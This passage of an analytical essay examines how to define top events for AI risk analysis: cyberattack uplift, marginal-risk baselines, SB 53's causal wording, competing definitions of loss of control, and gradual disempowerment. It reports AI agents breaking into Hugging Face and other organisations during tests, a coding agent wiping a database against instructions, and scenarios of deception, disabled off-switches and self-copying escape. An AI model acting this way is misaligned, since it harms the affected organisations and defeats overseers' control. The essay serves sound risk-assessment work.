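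Expert time was the main constraint. The team invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated uplift for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, which required about 50 estimates from each person. For the other scenarios, the team had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

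With the best AI of October 2025, estimated losses were above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and amateur phishing had the largest increase. For a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both tests, the estimates were even higher. Estimated losses were below the baseline in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, and small reductions in several factors had a large combined effect. But Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which removed some very high values and so lowered the average. The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI makes such attacks less harmful.

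Murray and colleagues distinguish "volume uplift", the growth in the number of attacks, from "efficacy uplift", the growth in their success rate. Both are 1.5 in the invented example, so together they multiply losses by 2.25. Either increase alone would add $5 million, but together they add $12.5 million because the extra attempts also succeed more often. In the nine models, no single factor accounted for most of the uplift across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

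The uncertainty is very large. For the ransomware scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. A few very high values also pulled the human average above the middle half of the range.

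Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their models assume that attackers get past all of a developer's safeguards and that defenders don't improve, which would tend to make the estimates too high. The estimates could also be too low if the simulated experts are too cautious about quantities. In addition, the AI that the study treated as state of the art solved only about half of Cybench and an eighth of BountyBench, and AI has improved a great deal since. The method will probably stay useful longer than the numbers, because people can use it to find which factor they disagree about.

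### The dispute over marginal risk

Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a model and the risk at some baseline. In the invented example, both $12.5 million and $2.5 million are marginal risks. Alaga and Chen (2025) reviewed developers' safety policies in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* and found them inconsistent about whether the baseline is a world without modern AI or one that includes the most dangerous models already available.

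Comparing outcomes with a world without modern AI is fairly easy to defend. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends asking whether AI models create risks beyond those that society already accepts from older technology, such as search engines. Otherwise, an analysis could blame a model for repeating information found in any library. Koessler and colleagues prefer to measure marginal risk, the increase over a baseline, for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, and total risk for new ones, such as AI systems that go rogue. They also prefer to measure the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

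Whether a developer may use earlier or rival models as the baseline is harder to settle, because that baseline moves with every release. Suppose a developer may release any model that adds no more than 15% to the losses from existing models. The newest model in the example adds 12.5%, so it would pass. Six more releases that each added 12.5% would also pass, but together they would double annual losses, from $22.5 million to about $45.6 million. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a "slippery slope", especially for models that anyone can download. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers heightened marginal risk a reason to include a danger in a safety framework, but according to Williams and colleagues it has also warned of "risk creep".

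Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to marginal risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for instance, allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar clause.

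Defenders of the practice reply that a developer can control only its own releases. If criminals can already cause $20 million of losses with a rival's model, withholding the new model prevents at most $2.5 million, and expensive safeguards on the new model may achieve very little. Total risk is also harder to measure than the difference between two models. To prevent a race to the bottom, OpenAI requires itself to rigorously confirm that the other model is dangerous and less protected, judge that overall risk won't meaningfully increase, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

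This reply works only if attackers would otherwise use the rival's model. Williams and colleagues point out that attackers may not know about the more dangerous model, may find it hard to switch to, or may get more from using two models together. Accidents are different because, for example, a model that gives harmful medical advice does more harm as more people use it, regardless of how other models behave. Developers also know little about their rivals' safeguards, and they benefit commercially from concluding that those safeguards are weak.

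The forum post *marginal risk is bs* argues that one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total risk, because there are only three to ten frontier developers, depending on how one counts. If the total were a hundred times too high, a tenth of it would still be ten times too high. This argument assumes that the developers' contributions roughly add up to the total. If their models are interchangeable, each developer's marginal risk can be close to zero while the total is enormous, which is another reason not to judge the total by each developer's marginal risk.

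The two baselines suit different decisions. A developer choosing whether to release a model needs to know what the release would change, while a government deciding how much risk from AI to allow needs to know the total risk or the increase since before AI. Publishing both figures each time would reveal a gradual rise in risk. Koessler and colleagues also warn that if the baseline includes rivals' expected future models, each company could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

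A baseline without AI becomes more hypothetical every year. Defenders also use AI, and Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) say in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that an estimate of marginal risk should anticipate how defences will change. If AI-assisted defence cut the success rate in the example from 3% back to 2%, losses would be $15 million, which is $5 million more than before AI instead of $12.5 million more. An analyst should say whether the comparison removes AI from everyone or only from the attackers.

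### The system boundary and the time window

A definition also has to specify whose AI it covers. A limit on the risk from each model can permit a large total risk. If 20 models each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 18%. A limit for each developer has the same problem on a smaller scale, while a limit for all AI doesn't establish what any particular developer has to do.

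The boundary of a single model is unclear too. Jackson and colleagues assess whole AI systems, including the tools and software around a model, because a model that can run programs and browse the internet can do more than one that only answers questions. Customers may add those tools after release, so the analyst must decide whether an estimate covers only the product as sold or also what people can build with it.

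OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a definition limited to outcomes caused by "a released model" would exclude that break-in. It might also exclude an attack with a stolen model. A definition that covers internal use has to include the developer's own staff, computers and experiments among the possible causes.

The period over which risk is measured can matter as much as the baseline. Murray and colleagues estimate risk over one year, but a constant 1% annual chance of catastrophe becomes almost 5% over five years, and a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Marginal risk may not last as long. If a rival matched the newest model in the example after six months, the newest model's marginal risk of $2.5 million a year would total only $1.25 million, even if criminals kept using it for years.

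A version of the blackout event that settles most of these points might be:

> During 2027, an attack leaves at least one million people without mains electricity for the same unbroken 72 hours. The attackers used a model trained by developer A, whether or not A had released it, and they would have failed without any AI.

An analyst can count an outcome as caused by AI if the attackers used developer A's model and would have failed without any AI. The outcome then counts even if a rival's equally capable model could have replaced A's. This definition also includes an attack in which A's model only corrected the spelling and another model did the rest, so the analyst might add that A's model must have carried out a step the attack needed.

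### The causal wording of SB 53

California's SB 53 covers the risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm above the law's severity threshold. This test is looser than requiring that the harm couldn't have happened without the model, because a model that gave the skilled group substantial help could materially contribute to an attack the group would have managed anyway. It is stricter than requiring only that the group used the model, since correcting the group's spelling would hardly count as a material contribution. But the law doesn't define the phrase, so a court would have to decide whether raising the chance of success from 90% to 95% was enough. More than one model could meet the test for the same harm.

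The law also sets a limited baseline by excluding risks from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from sources other than foundation models (the broader class that includes frontier models). A developer can therefore cite a textbook or a website, but not a rival's model. This baseline is close to the comparison with a world before modern AI, but it covers only information, not other help such as carrying out the steps of an attack.

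Under the law's cyberattack provision, an attack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. This condition has little to do with causation. If people direct all 150 attempts in the example, none counts, no matter how much AI improved the attackers' chances or how large the losses were.

SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use as well as from release. It doesn't specify what period the assessment must cover, so one developer could assess the risk over a single year and another over a model's whole life. For a model that stays in use for years, one estimate could be several times the other.

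## Defining loss of control

Lawmakers, companies and researchers list loss of control among the main dangers of frontier AI, and some analysts have used it as a top event. These groups disagree about what it means. Under some definitions it happens whenever an AI agent ignores an instruction, and under others it has never happened. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, quotes an AI policy practitioner who calls the term "poorly defined to date".

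Other industries have no single definition of "loss of control" that AI risk analysis could adopt. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found that in aviation the term can mean an aircraft leaving its intended flight path or a remote pilot being unable to command a drone. In the nuclear industry it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a lost radioactive source.

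### Published definitions compared

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, describes scenarios in which one or more AI systems are no longer under anyone's control and regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". The EU's Code of Practice, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The central event in a bow-tie study from a June 2026 preprint is the "loss of human control over advanced AI with autonomous strategic agency".

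Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research describe three degrees instead of giving one definition. A "Deviation", which they don't count as loss of control, causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control causes permanent harm of the greatest possible severity, such as human extinction.

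| Definition | Who loses control | Of what | Can people recover? | Must there be harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Everyone | One or more general-purpose AI systems | Only at extreme cost, or not at all | No |
| EU Code of Practice | "Humans" | A model | Not specified | Not in the definition itself |
| Apollo Research, Bounded | Not specified | An AI system | Yes, with difficulty | Yes, roughly $1.4 billion or more |
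| Apollo Research, Strict | Humanity | An AI system | No | Yes, extinction or something comparable |
| Bow-tie study | Humans | Advanced AI with "autonomous strategic agency" | Not specified | No |

None of these definitions sets a minimum duration, although Strict loss of control must be permanent. An agent that ignored its operator for ten minutes could meet the EU's definition.

If someone steals a model, whether this counts as loss of control depends on who has to lose it. The developer can't shut down the stolen copy, but the thieves can. Under the Safety Report's definition this isn't loss of control, because somebody still controls the model. The EU's definition refers to "humans", which could mean the developer or people in general, so it doesn't settle the case. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that control is always relative to who has it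 and at what level, and defines it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because AI disrupts something they rely on, and they have been losing some degree of control for a long time. This definition is too broad for a catastrophic top event, but it gives analysts a good reason to specify who loses control.

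The word "model" in the EU's definition is also a problem. An agent could install an ordinary program, which is not a model, on someone else's computer. The developer could then switch off the model at once and still have no control over the program.

The word "reliably" makes the EU's definition very broad if we read it literally. Stix and colleagues mention a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. In both cases a human couldn't reliably direct the model. They argue that the Code can't be meant to cover such cases, because it treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market. This seems right, but then the limit on severity comes from another part of the Code, not from the definition.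 A 2025 bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has an even broader definition, which includes any AI system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators".

### Whether recovery must be impossible

The definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) included the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which the 2026 edition replaced with "extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the older phrase.

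An event can fit one wording but not the other. Suppose an agent copies itself onto rented servers in ten countries, and for a day nobody knows how to find all the copies. Then an engineer discovers a list of them and deletes them. This event fits only the 2025 wording, because for that day there was no clear path to regaining control, but regaining it cost little. Now suppose everyone knows that stopping a different system requires switching off all of a country's data centres for a month. This event fits only the 2026 wording, because the path is clear but ruinously expensive.

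Both versions also fail the clarity test. The all-knowing judge would have to ask to whom a path must be "clear" and what counts as "extremely costly". The newer wording is easier to fix, because an analyst can replace "extremely costly" with an amount of money or a number of people cut off from essential services.

Stix and colleagues set their lower limit at about $1.4 billion by adjusting a threshold from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks for inflation. The assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses. For floods, earthquakes and attacks on physical infrastructure, the threshold was $100 million, and using that figure instead would have lowered the limit tenfold.

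They chose the higher figure partly because it fitted the literature. In the 130 works they reviewed, they found 40 scenarios that matched at least one of four official definitions, but only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. Eight of these were Bounded and four, all human extinction, were Strict. The least costly of the 12 was estimated at about $30 billion. Any lower limit up to that amount would have sorted the scenarios the same way, so they are weak evidence for $1.4 billion in particular.

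Their scheme is meant to have two dimensions, severity and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). In practice they use the same estimate of economic damage for both, so each scenario's two scores are always equal. They acknowledge that money is an imperfect proxy. An AI system that nobody could ever switch off but that did no economic damage would score zero for persistence, even though the Safety Report would count it as loss of control.

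### A fault tree from 2016

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by an AI much more intelligent than humans in all respects. In this scenario, people build a "seed" AI that repeatedly improves itself until it is superintelligent and could dominate the world if it chose to. It then causes a major global catastrophe.

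Six conditions must all hold, so an AND gate joins them. Three concern whether the AI gains power:

- superintelligence through self-improvement is possible
- someone builds the seed AI
- containment fails

The other three concern how it uses that power:

- human attempts to make its goals safe fail
- it doesn't make its own goals safe
- nothing deters it from acting on them

Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that "it is not inherently catastrophic for humanity to lose control of its own destiny". Loss of control is therefore an intermediate event in their tree, and the top event is the catastrophe that may follow.

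If loss of control were the top event, the model would not need the three conditions on the AI's use of power, because humanity has lost control whether or not the AI then does any harm. If each of the six conditions has a probability of 0.5 given the ones before it, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5^6, or about 1.6%, and the probability of losing control is 0.5^3, or 12.5%. A research programme that halved the chance of unsafe goals would halve the probability of catastrophe but leave the probability of losing control unchanged, so the choice of top event determines whether the programme looks worth funding.

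Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they thought many of them too uncertain. Where they didn't know whether one safeguard or several had to fail, they drew a gate marked "AND/OR?". They also added branches for designs and failures nobody had thought of. The tree is now mainly of historical interest because it covers only one route, in which an AI improves itself to superintelligence. It leaves out, for example, a group of ordinary AI agents breaking into a company's computers.

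### The bow-tie study of 2026

The bow-tie study of June 2026 assigns probabilities. Six threats are to the left of its central event, each with two or three barriers that might stop it. Six consequences, from the collapse of infrastructure to human extinction, are to the right, with barriers of their own. The study covers the period to 2070.

The probability that a threat leads to loss of control is its base probability multiplied by the failure probability of each of its barriers. For deceptive alignment, the study uses a base probability of 0.2 and barrier failure probabilities of 0.6 for training the AI to accept correction, 0.5 for monitoring it, and 0.45 for general alignment techniques. The probability of loss of control from this threat is therefore 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45, or 2.7%. The following figures for all six threats are based on the study's central values, with some rounding.

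| Threat | Base probability | Chance that all its barriers fail | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway self-improvement | 15% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| Power-seeking | 18% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| Deceptive alignment | 20% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Values that nobody can correct | 12% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| Subverted off-switches | 14% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| Malicious misuse of an aligned AI | 10% | 24.8% | 2.5% |
| *Total* | | | *12.4%* |

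The study then replaces each input with a range and draws values from these ranges 1,000 times. The median probability of losing control is 12.8%, and 90% of the results are between 11.3% and 14.4%. The base probabilities of the threats affect the result most. It ranges from about 8.2% when they are all at the low end of their ranges to about 17.9% when they are all at the high end.

These numbers rest almost entirely on judgement. The study takes its inputs from books, papers, surveys and a few online sources, but many of the figures are marked in its notes as inferred by the authors, with "no direct quote" to support them. The failure rate for containment, for instance, comes partly from informal games in which one person plays an AI and tries to talk another into letting it out. Touzet and colleagues recommend two steps that the bow-tie study does not take: asking experts in a structured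 way, with a check on how accurate their judgements are, and modelling how the probabilities depend on each other.

The narrow range is misleading because the computer draws every input independently, so high values for some tend to cancel out low values for others. But the same barriers protect against several threats, and if alignment techniques work badly against deception, they will probably work badly against self-improvement too. The total is about 4% if every input is at the bottom of its range and about 30% if every input is at the top. Even this wider range covers only the uncertainty that the authors wrote down.

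The study also reports that its result agrees with expert estimates, but this is weak support because several inputs come from the same experts' estimates of the overall risk. Those estimates presumably already allow for safeguards, and the study then lowers the risk for safeguards again.

The study reports an expected severity of 1.85 out of 10 if control is lost, and concludes that safeguards would limit the damage in most cases. This appears to be a mistake. The formula multiplies the severity of each consequence by the probability of losing control, so the score is low mainly because the event is unlikely. Without that factor, the central values give about 14, which exceeds the ten-point scale because the formula adds up six separate consequences.

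The wording of the central event affects the result as much as any input does. The study defines neither "control" nor "strategic agency". A fifth of the total comes from malicious misuse of an aligned AI, which the Safety Report's definition would exclude, since an AI that obeys a criminal is under the criminal's control. It would also exclude cases where people regain control without extreme cost. The study places emergency shutdown and isolation to the right of its central event, where they limit human marginalisation or extinction, and gives them failure probabilities of 0.7 and 0.65. If the definition required loss of control to persist despite both measures, they would move to the left of the event.

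| Central event | Probability by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Loss of control as the study models it | 12.4% |
| Loss of control, leaving out misuse of an aligned AI | 10.0% |
| Loss of control, leaving out misuse, that neither emergency shutdown nor isolation reverses | 4.5% |

All three figures use the study's own central values, and the lowest is just over a third of the highest. The threats also overlap with the outcome. "Irreversible value lock-in" appears on both sides of the bow-tie, as both a cause and a consequence of losing control. Similarly, an AI that has disabled its off-switch has arguably escaped control already.

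### "Inability to control" in a survey question

One of the study's sources is a series of surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. In the 2023 survey, by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction or disempowerment was 5%, but it was 10% when the question named "human inability to control" advanced AI as the cause. The 2022 survey had the same two medians.

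The averages were much closer, at 16.2% and 19.4% in 2023. Many people answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. Naming the cause probably had some effect, but the doubling of the median exaggerates it. Neither survey defined control, so some respondents may have imagined a sudden takeover and others a long decline. Both surveys are also dated, since the researchers answered well before AI agents began to break into other organisations' computers.

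### Two incidents from 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a good test of the definitions. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents were the likely attackers, and then moved to contain them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part.

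At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that its staff or contractors had misconfigured. The earliest test was in April, according to Anadolu Agency.

| Definition | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | No, unless containing the agents was extremely costly | No, unless stopping the models was extremely costly |
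| EU Code of Practice, read literally | Yes | Arguable, because the models may have followed badly configured instructions |
| Apollo Research | Deviation, unless losses exceeded about $1.4 billion | Deviation, unless losses exceeded about $1.4 billion |
| Bow-tie study | Unclear without a definition of "strategic agency" | Unclear for the same reason |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Yes | Yes |

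The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. For a week after it ended, OpenAI apparently didn't know that its own agents had carried it out, so nobody was in a position to regain control. Under the Safety Report's 2025 wording, one could argue that there was no clear path to regaining control during that week. The week doesn't matter under the 2026 wording, which depends on how difficult it would have been to stop the agents once somebody tried.

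The 2026 Safety Report, published in February, explicitly distinguishes loss of control from unwanted behavior by present-day systems. It describes the relevant abilities as rudimentary and seen mainly in laboratory experiments. The summer's incidents have made that description out of date, but they still don't meet the definition of loss of control. They could have led to an event that did if the agents had spread copies of themselves around the world before OpenAI noticed.

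### The case for a broad term and the case for a strict one

A broad term is useful for early warning because it covers small failures, which happen often enough to study. Severe loss of control may never happen, or may happen only once, so nobody can estimate its frequency by counting cases. Stix and colleagues exclude Deviations from their definition but accept that some may be "canaries in the coal mine" for something worse. They also warn that people may struggle to say when they lost control, because the damage can come long afterwards. *Signals in the Noise* describes the Institute for Security and Technology's scale of warning levels from 0 to 5, which lets observers record a worsening situation before it becomes a disaster.

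*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also starts from a broad definition, under which developers lose control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. However, its review of the evidence covers only AI that seeks power, so it leaves out systems that are unpredictable but don't seek power, even though they fit the definition.

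The case for a strict term is that a minor incident shouldn't count as a catastrophe. *Signals in the Noise* acknowledges that a chatbot bypassing one of its own restrictions is technically a loss of control event. If officials hear about "loss of control" every week and nothing terrible follows, they may stop paying attention, and Stix and colleagues worry about this kind of "crying wolf". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the Safety Report's definition because catastrophic cases need a different and more urgent response. It then separates cases where recovery is extremely costly from those where it is impossible. This distinction is useful to an emergency team, which can still try to regain control in the first kind of case but not in the second.

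Using a single top event for every loss of control would also let frequent small incidents obscure rare large ones, as costly cyberattacks can obscure deadly ones. If operators lost and quickly regained control of AI agents 20 times a year, halving a 0.01 yearly chance of an irreversible escape would barely change the expected number of incidents.

### Several events instead of one

A graded scale avoids some of this by separating small incidents from large ones. It works well for reporting incidents, but less well for a fault tree, in which an event either happens or doesn't. Two incidents at the same level may also have nothing in common except the scale of the damage. A swarm of agents that shuts down ports and a trading system that wrecks a bank could both be Bounded loss of control, but they would need quite different safeguards.

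It seems better to use several events and keep "loss of control" as the heading above them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) partly does this by splitting the term into sudden and gradual loss of control. In Chin's example of the sudden kind, the event is that an AI creates biological weapons and builds drones. In the gradual kind, where people hand power to AI over time, the event is that AI displaces human labour. Chin describes what happens in both events without needing the word "control".

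For the sudden kind, an analyst might use the following four events. The numbers in them are only illustrations.

| Name | Event | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | An AI agent enters another organisation's computers, and neither that organisation nor the agent's operator has authorised it | Early warning, and data on how often safeguards fail |
| Failed shutdown | An AI system keeps running for 72 hours after its developer first tries to stop it, and no person or organisation is directing it | Testing shutdown plans |
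| Irrecoverable system | For a whole year, nobody can stop or redirect an AI system without cutting off electricity or internet access for ten million people | Deciding what developers must prevent at almost any cost |
| Mass harm | An AI system that nobody is directing kills more than a stated number of people within a year | Comparing the risk with other dangers |

Both of the 2026 incidents would count as unauthorised access. The intrusion into Hugging Face would count as a failed shutdown only if the agents had kept going for three days after OpenAI first tried to stop them. Neither incident would count as an irrecoverable system, so an analyst could take both seriously without calling either a catastrophe. The wording still needs some work, because the judge in the clarity test might ask, for example, whether a copy of the system on another computer is the same system.

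Defining small and large events separately also shows how far the small ones can serve as a proxy for the large ones. Break-ins by AI agents could double in a year without doubling the risk of an irrecoverable system, because better monitoring could lower the share of break-ins that escalate. Some routes to an irrecoverable system don't involve a break-in. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points out that people could lose control by deliberately releasing highly agentic AI systems. A government that counted only break-ins would have no warning before such a release.

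## Harms that build up without a single event

People could also lose control slowly, by handing one task after another to AI, without any break-in or release that an analyst could put at the top of a fault tree. This possibility leads to an objection to the whole method:

1. A fault tree needs a top event that either happens or doesn't.
2. Some of the outcomes people fear from AI are slow changes, and there is no moment at which they happen.
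3. A list of top events therefore leaves those outcomes out.

The standard method does need such an event, but a slow change can still include a moment that an analyst can use as the event. Children grow up gradually, yet the law sets one day on which they become adults. The objection succeeds only if nobody can find or choose a similar moment for slow harms from AI.

Chin met this difficulty when dividing catastrophic risks into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For environmental harm, the hazard is energy-intensive data centres and the "event" is growing use of carbon-intensive power. Chin accepts that no single event triggers this harm, because it is a continuous process. Chin's event for gradual loss of control, "AI displaces human labour", doesn't happen at a single moment either, so the judge in the clarity test would have to ask how much labour must be displaced.

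### A slow decline that ends in collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the "decisive" hypothesis, a superintelligent AI causes a sudden event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions that interact and weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

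Her example is set in 2040. Faked recordings have made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and governments busy with their own crises can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

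This account does contain an event, arguably two: the blackout and the collapse. An analyst could put the collapse at the top of a tree, above an AND gate that joins the blackout to society's inability to recover from it. Suppose the yearly chance of such a blackout stays at 0.001, but the chance that society can't recover from one rises from 1% to 30% as trust and institutions decay. The yearly chance of collapse then rises thirtyfold, from 0.00001 to 0.0003, but an analyst who tracked only cyberattacks would see no change because attacks are no more frequent.

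Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points to how Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but most economies were growing again within a year or two, so it gives little evidence that the world couldn't recover.

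### Disempowerment without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow harm that needs no final shock. Kulveit and colleagues think economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy, but more because these systems can't run without human work. Pay for labour has made up around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and it gives workers the money to buy what companies sell. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders.

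If AI can do this work better or more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge will lose business to companies that don't. A government that depends on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some states that depend on oil revenue. The changes also reinforce each other, because companies can spend their growing wealth on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. All of this could happen even if no AI system malfunctions or seeks power and each one does exactly what its owner asked.

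Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this harm. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than they are today but have a shrinking say in how the economy and the state work. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. An analyst could define an event for the absolute kind by counting people who can't afford food. It is harder to define one for the relative kind, which can happen while GDP rises, elections still take place and nobody dies.

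### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process down. He thinks they treat society as passive, although disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance, as when the Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812 and Hollywood writers demanded rules on AI in 2023. He also expects outcomes to differ between countries. The European Union, which protects workers more strongly, may absorb the shock better than the United States, so he doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it.

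The criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh describes citizens who resist surveillance, although in her account governments respond by increasing it. Kulveit and colleagues explain that resistance might fail because a state with AI-run police could predict unrest and stop it early. The Luddites are also a doubtful precedent, because Jedlička himself accepts that the direct effect of such revolts was often brief.

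But neither account shows that every attempt to reverse the trend must fail. An analyst can include this point in the tree by making "attempts to restore human influence fail" a separate event and joining it to the loss of influence with an AND gate. The analyst then has to justify that event's probability instead of assuming it is 1.

### Turning a slow change into an event

Analysts usually define a gradual harm as an event by choosing a measurable quantity X, a level c and a date T. The event occurs if X passes c for the first time before T, which gives a yes-or-no outcome even when X changes slowly. Climate scientists do much the same when they ask whether warming will exceed 1.5°C by a given year.

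Kulveit and colleagues suggest several quantities that could serve as X, including labour's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make. Another candidate, closer to their worry about governments, is the share of consequential public decisions that people can still reverse. An analyst might write:

> Each year, a national audit office randomly samples 1,000 decisions in which a public body detained someone, refused them a benefit or a visa, or took their child into care. A decision counts as reversible if an official or a court could overturn it within 90 days without an AI system's approval. The event happens if any audit up to the end of 2040 finds that fewer than half of the sampled decisions are reversible.

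The analyst can now trace the causes of the top event. For it to occur, public bodies must have handed many of these decisions to AI systems, and people must be unable to overturn the results in time. People might be unable to do so because agencies have dismissed the staff who knew how to judge a case, the courts have a long backlog, or nobody can follow the system's reasons. These causes can all develop slowly, but the fault tree still has an ordinary top event.

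### Where to set the level

The choice of c can determine the answer. Suppose the first audit, at the end of 2026, finds that 95% of decisions are reversible. An expert believes this share will fall by a steady 1, 2, 4 or 6 percentage points a year until it reaches zero, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% respectively. The same beliefs produce all of the following forecasts.

| Level | Chance of falling below it by the end of 2040 | By the end of 2050 |
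|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 100% |
| 50% | 30% | 60% |
| 20% | 10% | 30% |

A government could agree with the expert about everything and still describe the danger as either unlikely or certain, depending on the level and date it chose. Reporting several levels and dates is therefore safer, as with thresholds for deaths.

A level set just above a tipping point is less arbitrary than others. If agencies would stop training people to judge cases once the share fell below 70%, the decline would probably speed up from there, so a level slightly above 70% would give a useful warning. Nobody yet knows where such tipping points are. Kulveit and colleagues list them as a question for research, and Kasirzadeh leaves the values of her "critical thresholds" for other work.

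She does suggest updating thresholds regularly as AI and society change. That makes sense for a monitoring programme but is risky for a top event. If officials lowered the threshold from 50% to 40% because the public had become used to decisions by AI, and kept making such changes, they could keep postponing the event while the harm grew. Each change would also make earlier forecasts useless for comparison.

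### When the measure drifts from what matters

X is a proxy, and it can stay high while what it represents disappears. An official may have the power to overturn an AI system's decision but never use it, because checking takes hours and disagreeing looks reckless. Kulveit and colleagues expect something like this in government, where politicians formally decide but rely on AI for advice on what to pass and even on what the law says. The auditors would still find that nearly every decision was reversible. They could detect the problem by planting some plainly wrong decisions and counting how many the officials corrected.

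X also depends on which decisions are sampled. If people can reverse 900 of 1,000 decisions, X is 90%. If the government adds 9,000 parking fines to the list, all easy to cancel, X rises to 99% even though nobody has gained influence over the original 1,000.

A deeper problem is that X measures whether some person can reverse a decision, regardless of who that person is. A dictator who could overturn anything would push the share to 100%. An analyst who cares about citizens' influence as well as human influence needs a second measure, such as how often people win appeals against the government. Adding measures helps, but each can drift in the same way from what it is meant to track, just as a count of annulled elections would miss undiscovered campaigns.

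### Crossings that people undo

The event happens the first time an audit finds a share below half, even if the next audit finds 80%. Such a recovery could easily happen. Kasirzadeh draws her accumulative path as a zigzag to allow for temporary recoveries, and Jedlička expects some trends to reverse.

Chance can also produce a crossing. If the true share stays at 52%, the share in a random sample of 1,000 decisions will be below half about one time in ten. Over ten yearly audits, the chance of at least one false crossing is nearly two in three. The analyst can prevent most of these by requiring five low audits in a row, which in this example has about a one in 100,000 chance of happening in any given five years. But the analyst then couldn't say the event had happened until four years after the first low audit.

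Because people fear permanent loss most, the analyst might add the irreversibility clause "and nobody can bring the share back above half within twenty years." The all-knowing judge could apply this if the analyst also said how difficult recovery must be to count as impossible, a question that also arises in defining loss of control. Everyone else would have to wait up to twenty years to find out, and a government that waited for confirmation would, by definition, be unable to repair the loss.

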